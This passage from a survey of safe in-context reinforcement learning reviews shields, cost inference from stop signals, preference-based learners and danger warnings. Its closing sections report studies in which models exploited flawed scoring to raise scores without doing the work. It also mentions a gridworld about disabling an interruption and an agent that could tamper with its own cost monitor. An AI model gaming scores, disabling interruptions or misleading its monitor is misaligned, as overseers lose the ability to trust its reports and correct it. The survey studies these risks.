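The survey argues that average return and tests on held-out tasks are not enough to show that an agent adapts to change. It recommends measuring how quickly an agent recovers after a change and how much outdated context harms it, while varying how often changes occur and how visible they are. For safety, the most important figure would be the cost the agent accumulates between the change and its recovery, which an average over the whole run could hide.

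### Detecting unfamiliar states

A shield could become more cautious if it detected that its predictions no longer applied. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built such a filter for robots that work from camera images. It estimates how uncertain its learned model's predictions are and classes a situation as unfamiliar when that uncertainty exceeds a threshold set by conformal calibration. The filter steers the robot away from known failures and unfamiliar situations. They tested it in simulation and on a physical Franka robot arm, where it detected potential dangers in advance and proposed safe, familiar actions.

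But a model can be wrong without being uncertain. *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) points out that a group of networks may agree closely even when their predictions differ from what the robot observes. The Q-Barrier's four critics can also agree closely on a wrong estimate.

Cao and Bansal's filter instead compares the latent state the model predicted with the one it infers from the next observation. It uses recent errors to set a radius around its current estimate and evaluates safety at the worst latent state within that radius. Suppose the safety value is 0.3 at the estimated state and falls by 2 for each unit of distance in the most dangerous direction. With a radius of 0.05, the worst value is 0.2, and the robot may continue. If poor predictions widen the radius to 0.2, the worst value is −0.1, and the filter intervenes. Cao and Bansal prove a finite-time guarantee on how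 often the radius covers the error. In simulation and hardware experiments, the filter had significantly fewer failures than earlier latent filters and still allowed the robot to complete its tasks.

The Q-Barrier already has most of what a similar check would need, because its training produces a latent dynamics model that the deployed shield does not use. The check would compare the model's predictions with each new latent state and would require no weight updates. But it would miss inconsistent cost critics like those in SafeDarkRoom, where the latent predictions were accurate.

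Hidden hazards are even harder to avoid, because an agent that senses only its own position gets no warning when an obstacle moves into its path. Its first unexpected observation may be the collision. The agent also can't avoid everything unfamiliar, because in a new task it has to visit unfamiliar places to find the goal.

Neither of the two hardware studies used a frozen in-context learner. SCARED, Safe AD, the Q-Barrier, BarrierFormer and the diabetes policies have been tested only in simulation. None of these studies therefore shows whether a frozen policy that learns from its own record of costs can stay safe on a physical robot.

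## When the safety signal is a stop, a comparison or a sentence

SCARED, Safe AD and the Q-Barrier all receive a correct numerical cost after every action, because their simulators compute one. Outside a simulator, the designer may have only a supervisor with a stop button, a reviewer who can tell which of two runs was better, or a monitor that prints a short warning. Most research on these weaker signals uses policies trained for a single task or language models, so it is only indirectly relevant to the policies described so far.

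### Finding the unsafe step

Suppose an agent enters ten new cells, exactly one of which is hazardous, and a supervisor reviews the run after the tenth step and stops it. If the agent received a cost after every action, it could identify the hazardous cell from its context. With only the stop, each cell has a 10 percent chance of being the hazard. On a second run, the agent repeats the first six cells and then enters four different ones, and the supervisor lets it continue. The hazard must be among the last four cells of the first run, each of which now has a 25 percent chance.

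A third run through two of those four cells would leave only two candidates, whatever the outcome, but the agent would have a 50 percent chance of entering the hazard again. If it only needs a safe route, it can repeat the second run. Either way, the policy has to compare whole runs. SCARED's training never requires this, because its costs already identify individual steps.

If the only safety signal came at the end of an episode, the Q-Barrier's remaining budget would stay at its starting value throughout, so the shield would never become stricter.

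A supervisor who reacts immediately provides more information, because the last step before the stop is then the unsafe one. But the mistake may have come earlier. For example, a car that hits a wall at step 10 might have needed to brake at step 7.

### From a stop to a cost for each step

In *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL*, Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri (2024) used labels for segments of a run or the whole run. An evaluator marks a segment as unsafe if any state in it is unsafe. Every state in the segment gets the same label, and a network learns to class a state as unsafe if it appears more often in unsafe segments than in safe ones.

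This rule is overly cautious and classes some safe states as unsafe. For example, a safe stretch of road that leads to a dangerous junction may appear in 30 unsafe segments and 20 safe ones, so the network will class it as unsafe. The opposite error doesn't occur, because a truly unsafe state never appears in a safe segment. Chirra and colleagues therefore prove that a policy within budget under the inferred costs is also within budget under the true ones, provided the feedback covers every state.

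With one label per episode, their method trained a simulated HalfCheetah to a return of 2,113, with violations in 0.06 percent of steps. The best run of PPO-Lagrangian, which received the true costs, reached a return of 2,787, with violations in 0.42 percent of steps. In the driving tasks and those with small obstacles, they labeled every step. They did this for driving because an untrained policy was so unsafe that an evaluator would have marked every long segment as unsafe, and the network would have learned nothing from those labels.

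Their method also needs to know the budget. *TraCeS* (Low, Gong and Kumar, 2025) removes this requirement. Its network estimates the probability that a run has not yet broken the rule, as a product of one factor per step, and a sharp drop in this probability marks a suspicious step. The policy must produce acceptable runs at a chosen rate, such as 90 percent. This limits the probability of breaking the rule rather than the expected cost, but it relies on the network's estimates.

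Gelo, Nangue Tasse and colleagues (2026), in *Redistribution-based Cost Inference Improves Sparse Safe Offline RL*, work with logged runs that end at the first unsafe step. In their method, RCI, a recurrent network reads each run step by step and predicts whether it will end in a stop. The cost of a step is the change in this prediction:

$$\tilde c_t = \hat C_t - \hat C_{t-1} \;\text{ for } t < T, \qquad \tilde c_T = C(\tau) - \hat C_{T-1}.$$

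Here $\hat C_t$ is the prediction after step $t$, starting from zero, and $C(\tau)$ is 1 if the supervisor stopped the run and 0 otherwise. Suppose the prediction is 0.1 after the first step, rises to 0.6 at step 7 when the car fails to brake, and reaches 0.8 at step 9. The supervisor stops the run at step 10. The costs are then 0.1 at step 1, 0.5 at step 7, and 0.2 at each of steps 9 and 10. If the run had instead ended at step 10 without a stop, that step would have a cost of −0.8 and the total would be zero.

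The intermediate predictions cancel, so the costs of a run always add up to $C(\tau)$. Every policy therefore has the same expected total cost before and after the redistribution, and Gelo and colleagues conclude that the same policies satisfy the budget and the same one is optimal. This holds however bad the predictions are, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that redistribution assigns cost to the right steps. A network that always predicts zero would put the whole cost back on the last step, and a random one would scatter it arbitrarily.

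The proof also adds up undiscounted costs, although the paper defines its constrained problem with discounting. With a discount factor of 0.99, a cost of 1 counts as 0.61 at step 50, but as 0.90 if the network moves it to step 10. A policy could therefore meet a discounted budget of 0.7 under the original label and exceed it after redistribution.

Each run ends at its first unsafe step, so its total cost is either 0 or 1, and its expected undiscounted cost is the probability that an unsafe step stops it. A budget of 0.05 therefore allows an unsafe step in at most 5 percent of runs. This limit is closer to state-wise safety than a budget that allows several collisions per episode.

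Gelo and colleagues tested RCI on simulated highway driving and on a robot arm that had to reach a target without entering a hazardous sphere. For each task they logged 5,000 episodes from policies trained to ignore safety. They report that violations fell roughly fivefold. On the highway task, return was not significantly lower than an unconstrained policy's (p = 0.35), but a test with only five training seeds could easily miss a moderate loss. Under a strict budget, the driving policy left the highway.

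Inaccurate stop signals also increased violations less with RCI than with the raw stop labels or with a classifier trained to recognise hazards. The team tested this by moving the signals by up to 15 steps in either direction and, separately, by flipping the labels of 20 percent of runs.

All three methods train the policy's weights on the task in which the policy will act, and none adapts to a new task at test time. Gelo and colleagues also acknowledge that their costs reflect statistical associations, so the costs identify risky situations rather than the actions that cause harm. If the RCI network were frozen and moved to a room with hidden hazards in new places, it would keep assigning costs to the old places.

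### Comparisons in the context

In-context learners can work without numerical rewards. Dong, He and colleagues (2026), in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice*, trained transformers whose context contains only preferences. Each entry shows either which of two actions was better in a given state or which of two whole trajectories was better. The weights stay frozen in the test tasks.

For comparisons between actions, their main method trains the policy $T_\theta$ directly on the choices by maximising

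$$\sum \log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\log T_\theta(a^+\mid s, D) - \lambda \log T_\theta(a^-\mid s, D)\big]\Big),$$

where $a^+$ is the preferred action, $a^-$ is the rejected one, $D$ is the context and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. The constant $\beta$ sets the scale, and $\lambda$ is between 0 and 1, so the training puts more effort into making good actions likely than into making bad ones unlikely. For comparisons between trajectories, a second network estimates a reward for each step from the context, and an existing ICRL method uses these estimates.

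The policies received at most three logged preference trajectories in each new task. In Dark Room, a Decision-Pretrained Transformer with full rewards did best, but the preference-based policies matched it when the context came from good behaviour. In a task where a robot hand must reach a target, the policy trained on action comparisons outperformed the transformer. Policies trained on comparisons between trajectories did worse, but they still outperformed an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm trained on the test task for 1,000 episodes.

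The comparisons between actions are more informative than they seem. Dong and colleagues generated them from the hidden reward, favouring the action with the higher advantage under the optimal policy. In Dark Room, the reward for most steps gives little information about where the goal is, but a preference for moving right over moving left tends to indicate its direction. A human reviewer could give these preferences only if they already knew the way to the goal.

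Dong and colleagues measured only reward, on tasks with no costs or hazards, so they did not test safety. The contexts were logs from other policies, so the agent did no exploring of its own that could have caused harm. The test tasks came from the same distribution as the training tasks.

Comparisons alone also can't establish a budget. In the model that generated the trajectory preferences, the probability of preferring one trajectory depends only on the difference between the two scores. If lower cost is the only criterion, costs of 8 and 12 produce the same preferences as costs of 0 and 4, even though only the trajectory with cost 0 is within a budget of 3. A reviewer could supply the missing information by comparing each trajectory with a reference trajectory known to be just within budget.

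### Scores in a language model's context

A language model can read a record of its own attempts without any special pretraining. In *Reward Is Enough*, Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025) gave a model a task and scored each answer, without changing the model's weights. Each new prompt contained all earlier answers and their scores, along with an instruction to try something new or to improve on the best answers so far.

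In the Game of 24, the model has to combine four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 rated each step of its own attempts from 0 to 3, and the prompt included these scores. With this feedback, it solved 90 percent of 100 problems at least once in 50 attempts. It solved 49 percent when the attempts were independent and the correct answer was picked out afterwards. It solved 47 percent with Self-Refine and 44 percent with Reflexion, two methods in which the model writes comments on its own attempts.

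Song and colleagues also tested 30 simulated science experiments, where the environment supplied the score. Their method outperformed the others by about 20 percent after enough attempts. Performance fell when they set all the scores to zero or kept only the last three attempts, so the model was using both the scores and the older attempts.

This work didn't test safety either, and its main measure suits safety poorly. A problem counts as solved if one attempt in 50 succeeds, and it would still count if each of the 49 failures broke a robot.

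### Danger warnings and rewritten rules

*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (Gallego, 2026) reports the most relevant experiment with warnings. A frozen language model plans a route through a small grid and receives its reward, plus an unexplained warning for each dangerous step. After three episodes, the model reads the results and writes up to ten rules for itself. The next round starts with these rules but without the earlier episodes. All three rounds use the same map.

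The table gives Claude Sonnet 4.6's median results over three runs, measured in the last round. The hidden score measures what the designer wants, and the model never sees it. In the reward-only version, the environment counted the dangerous steps but did not warn the model about them.

| Environment | Danger | Hidden score of a safe route | With warnings: score (dangerous steps) | Reward only: score (dangerous steps) |
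|---|---|---|---|---|
| Side Effects | Pushing a box into a corner | 43 | 43 (0) | 35 (3) |
| Off Switch | Disabling an interruption | 42 | 42 (0) | 38 (2) |
| Absent Supervisor | Crossing a forbidden tile | 41 | 25 (0) | 17 (2) |
| Boat Race | Going round the wrong way | 20 | 20 (0) | −10 (45) |
| Whisky and Gold | Taking an item that scrambles later actions | 44 | 44 (0) | 44 (0) |

Some of the rules were precise. In Side Effects, the model wrote about the box that "entering from the north is dangerous; entering from the west is safe." With Gemini 3 Flash, the median number of warnings was also zero in every environment, but one Boat Race run had 26. Gallego found similar results in five text tasks, such as migrating a database.

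An agent can act unsafely without triggering a warning. In Absent Supervisor, at least one run had no warnings but a hidden score of 25 or less, compared with 41 for a safe route. This is probably because a warning appears only when the hidden reward is lower than the visible one. When the supervisor is present, both rewards include the penalty for the forbidden tile, so crossing it triggers no warning.

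Gallego concludes that reflecting on reward alone makes agents less safe. Side Effects supports this, because the unsafe route earns slightly more visible reward. Boat Race is weaker evidence, because although the model abandoned the safe direction it began with, its visible reward also fell, from 10 to −5, so it was not trading safety for reward. The reward-only model also saw "No safety warnings" in its prompt after every episode, even when it had taken dangerous steps. The comparison therefore measures the effect of a false all-clear, which is worse than no safety information.

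False warnings on half of all harmless steps lowered the hidden score by 15 percent on average, but by 59 percent in Absent Supervisor. Gallego did not test missed warnings, which are probably more dangerous because they make an unsafe step look safe. The model had to take dangerous steps in the first round to learn anything, so warnings do not solve the first-episode problem. Because the map never changed, the experiment shows that a model can avoid a known hazard in later episodes, but not that its rules would help in a new environment. The grids have been public since 2017, so the models may have known them from training.

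Unlike the raw history that Song and colleagues use, a rule such as "never enter cell B" takes little space and survives after the collision that prompted it has dropped out of the context. Losing old evidence may have contributed to the Q-Barrier's decline in long runs, and rules could help with that. But a wrong rule can survive too, as when a model stopped once in the ten-cell example might write a rule to avoid all ten cells. If it then discards the first run, it can no longer use the second run to narrow the hazard down to four cells.

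*LiSA* (Kim, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) studies a guardrail, a frozen model that allows or refuses an AI agent's actions. Users occasionally report its mistakes, and the system keeps the original reports and rebuilds its rules from all of them. For each general rule, it counts the cases that support the rule, $s$, and those that contradict it, $c$. It uses the rule only if a low quantile of the distribution $\text{Beta}(1+s,\,1+c)$ is above a threshold. A rule with no contradictions therefore scores higher when more cases support it. At the 5 percent quantile, it scores 0.22 with one supporting case and 0.76 with ten.

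Kim and colleagues found that this guardrail outperformed other memory-based methods on three benchmarks and remained robust when 20 percent of the reports were wrong. It judges one request at a time, so the tests do not cover hazards that build up over several steps. *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety* (2026) applies a memory of experience to simulated household robots, which face hazards that emerge during a task. It reports a 30.3 percent gain in the safe success rate for one vision-language model.

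### When the score itself is wrong

A model that learns from scores in its context can learn to exploit flaws in the scoring. McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, gave four OpenAI models tasks with flawed scoring, showed them their scores and asked them to reflect and try again. With their weights unchanged, the models found ways to raise their scores without doing the work. In one task, GPT-4o mini did so in 2 percent of runs, compared with none of 10,000 single attempts without feedback. For the most affected model, the figure was 97 percent. These rates are weak evidence about ordinary use, because the tasks allowed a high score only through such exploits.

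SCARED's simulated robots can't tamper with their recorded costs. An agent that could influence its own monitor might learn to reduce the recorded cost instead of the harm, which would make its remaining budget look larger than it was.

Feedback can also mislead a model that cannot tamper with it. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied models that write a program, receive a failed test and revise the program over several turns. The team swapped the expected outputs of two tests, so that a correct program would fail both. All six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced fewer correct programs after this feedback than on their first attempt. Claude's results kept getting worse over the turns, though they had kept improving when the tests were correct. In most models, the most common error was to change their interpretation of the problem and solve a different one.

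Chen and colleagues then trained two smaller models with some deliberately wrong feedback and froze them again for testing. After ordinary training, one of them, Qwen3 8B, had fallen from 47.0 to 41.4 percent correct over the turns. With the new data, it rose from 47.7 to 50.5 percent, and the number of errors that followed the false tests fell from 855 to 85. It did slightly worse on a separate benchmark with correct tests, apparently because it had become slower to accept feedback. Engineers could similarly corrupt some of the costs in SCARED's training histories, but the policy might then need more than one collision before it avoided a real hazard.
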